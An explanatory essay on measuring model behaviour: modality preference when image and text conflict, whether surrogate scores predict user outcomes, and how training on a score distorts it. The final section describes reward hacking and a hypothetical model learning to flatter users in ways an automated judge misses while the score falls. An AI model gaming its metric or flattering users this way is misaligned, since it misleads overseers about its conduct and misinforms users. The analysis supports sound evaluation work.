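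Researchers often check that a model can answer correctly from either source alone, as Zhang and colleagues did before calculating their Vision Ratio. The slight blur lowered accuracy from the image alone by only 1.3 percentage points, but it lowered the share of answers that followed the image by more than 7 points. Two sources can therefore support almost equal accuracy but differ in how strongly they affect the model's choice, and this check would not detect the difference.

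*When Modalities Conflict* treats the choice as a combination of the model's relative uncertainty about each source and a more stable leaning. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) defines that leaning as the source the model favours when it is equally uncertain about both. In simplified form,

log-odds of following the text = a + b × (uncertainty about the image − uncertainty about the text)

where a is the leaning towards text and b is how strongly uncertainty affects the choice. If the right-hand side is 1, the model follows the text 73% of the time. That could happen because a is 1 and the evidence is balanced, or because a is 0 and the text is clearer. A single share cannot distinguish these cases, but a series of blurred images and weakened texts can.

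Evidence strength does not seem to fully explain which source a model follows. In Pan and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-OneVision was almost equally accurate with images (86.8%) and text (87.1%), but when the two conflicted, it followed the text 55% of the time and the image 33%. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) describes a similar mismatch with three sources. When each pointed to a different answer, a Qwen model followed audio 44.6% of the time, text 37.6% and images 17.2%, and models often did not follow the source they reasoned from best. Because accuracy is a coarse measure of evidence strength, these results make a stable leaning likely but do not prove it.

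In the behavioural sense, "the model prefers text" means only that it follows text more often under the tested conditions. *Compose and Fuse* defines preference this way, and choice shares directly support this kind of claim. A stronger claim is that the model has a stable disposition that would also appear with new questions, wordings and layouts. An even stronger claim is that the model has an inner liking for text, as a person might like one newspaper more than another.

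Consistency across formats is good evidence for a disposition. A team can vary the order of the sources, the answer labels, the topic and the clarity of the evidence, and check whether the preference keeps the same direction. If it reverses when the image comes after the text, the original result may still hold for the original format, but it does not show a general preference.

Consistency can't establish that a model likes what it favours, because a simple habit can be just as consistent. In ShelfSight, hosted models favoured products labelled "A" across many shelves, probably without liking the letter itself. A consistent tendency to favour text could likewise come from training data in which text was usually more reliable.

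Pan and colleagues studied how a model's attention heads, components that control how much it draws on different parts of its input, affect its answers when an image and text conflict. They replaced each head's activity during a conflict with its activity when the model had only the image or only the text, and measured the effect on the answer. This identified a small set of influential heads, and adjusting the most influential ones shifted answers towards either source on several benchmarks. These results are much better evidence of an internal mechanism for settling conflicts than choice shares are. But such a mechanism could exist whether or not the model likes one source more, and blinded ratings of the answers can't show whether it has such a liking either.

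### Whether changes in a score predict changes in an outcome

Companies often use a score as a surrogate for an outcome that is slower or harder to measure. The team might lower D by rewriting the model's instructions and expect users to judge their own drawings more realistically. That expectation is safe only if changes in D predict changes in users' self-assessments.

Agreement between the score and human ratings on single outputs doesn't establish that a product change's effect on the score predicts its effect on users. Schultzberg compares this to medicine, where a blood marker can correlate with survival across patients even though a drug's effect on the marker doesn't predict its effect on survival. The relevant unit is the whole intervention, so a company would need a series of past product changes, each with a measured effect on the score and on users, and the next change would have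 to be similar to those.

Small differences in a judge's accuracy can make such predictions wrong. In an example from the paper, a change raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. The judge accepts 90% of the good outputs from the old version but only 87% of those from the new one, and accepts 5% of the bad outputs from both.

Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

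A real improvement of 2.0 percentage points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. The signed errors under each condition would reveal the problem, but people might never check them because the judge is so accurate.

Schultzberg also analysed real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the effect on the rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks, after a correction for measurement noise. By the paper's decision rule, a headline's rating would have to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale to justify skipping a live test.

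This weak link is not very surprising, because a clear headline may satisfy readers' curiosity without a click. A rating of how enticing the headline was might have predicted clicks better. Schultzberg estimated the reliability of the rating effects at 0.93, so the example shows that even a precise score can predict an outcome poorly if it is poorly matched to it.

Even a fairly strong surrogate leaves many decisions open. In the paper's main simulated example, score changes explain 60% of the variation in outcome changes. If the company accepts at most a 10% risk of error for each decision, it can launch 14% of changes and reject 6% on the score alone. The other 80% still need a test with users. The company should also test a random sample of the changes it could decide by score, because otherwise it couldn't tell if the relationship between score and outcome had weakened.

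### When a proxy is enough

Many studies arguably don't need the whole chain of evidence. If the claim is that blinded readers find replies about a user's own drawing 0.48 points warmer, human warmth ratings are direct evidence for it. The team doesn't have to show that the extra warmth is undeserved or changes anyone's behaviour.

A proxy may also be good enough for decisions that are easy to reverse. A company with 50 possible prompts could use D to choose five for testing with users. The score would only have to do better than choosing at random, and the later test would catch most bad choices. For the same reason, the Gemini judge's verdict may be useful for finding responses that went along with a request, even though it is weak evidence of flattery.

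This reply is right as long as the claim stays limited. A paper may report a warmth difference in its results but call it flattery in its title, and readers will remember the title. The conclusion should name the quality that raters judged, the conditions and the models. For example, the ratings support "replies were warmer when the user had made the drawing", but not the more striking "the model flatters its users".

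### Training a model on the score

A score that measures a model adequately can stop doing so once developers train the model to raise it, because training favours any change that increases the score, including reward hacking that exploits what the score fails to measure.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, describe how this can happen with image generators. The generators they studied start with random noise and move it step by step towards a realistic image. Preference training then uses pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected. In simplified form, a common method called FlowDPO minimises

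error on the preferred image − error on the rejected image

The model can reduce this quantity by getting better at producing the preferred image or worse at producing the rejected one. The second term does not keep the results realistic, so the model may satisfy the preference more often while its images become less like those it originally learned to make.

In a small artificial example, FlowDPO moved the outputs towards the preferred region but also away from the shape formed by the original data. Han and colleagues added a term that keeps the model close to the preferred examples, which raised the result on their toy benchmark from 0.629 to 0.899. Combining FlowDPO with ordinary training on the preferred examples achieved 0.857, so most of the gain did not require the new method. Their mathematical result gives a condition under which an update causes drift, but does not imply that every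 update will. The researchers acknowledge that drift can be an improvement if the original model was poor.

How easily people notice the damage depends on the score. A score that checks only whether the lettering in an image is readable can rise while the rest of the picture visibly deteriorates. PickScore responds to the whole image, and Han and colleagues warn that drift is harder to spot with such a score because the results still look good.

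Human ratings collected before training describe the old model's outputs. If the team trained its model to reduce D, the model might learn to flatter users with phrases that the judge does not treat as warm. D would then fall while the difference in human ratings stayed the same. To check for this, the team would need new blinded ratings of the trained model's replies. It should also ask raters about qualities that the judge does not score, such as whether the comments on the drawings are still accurate.
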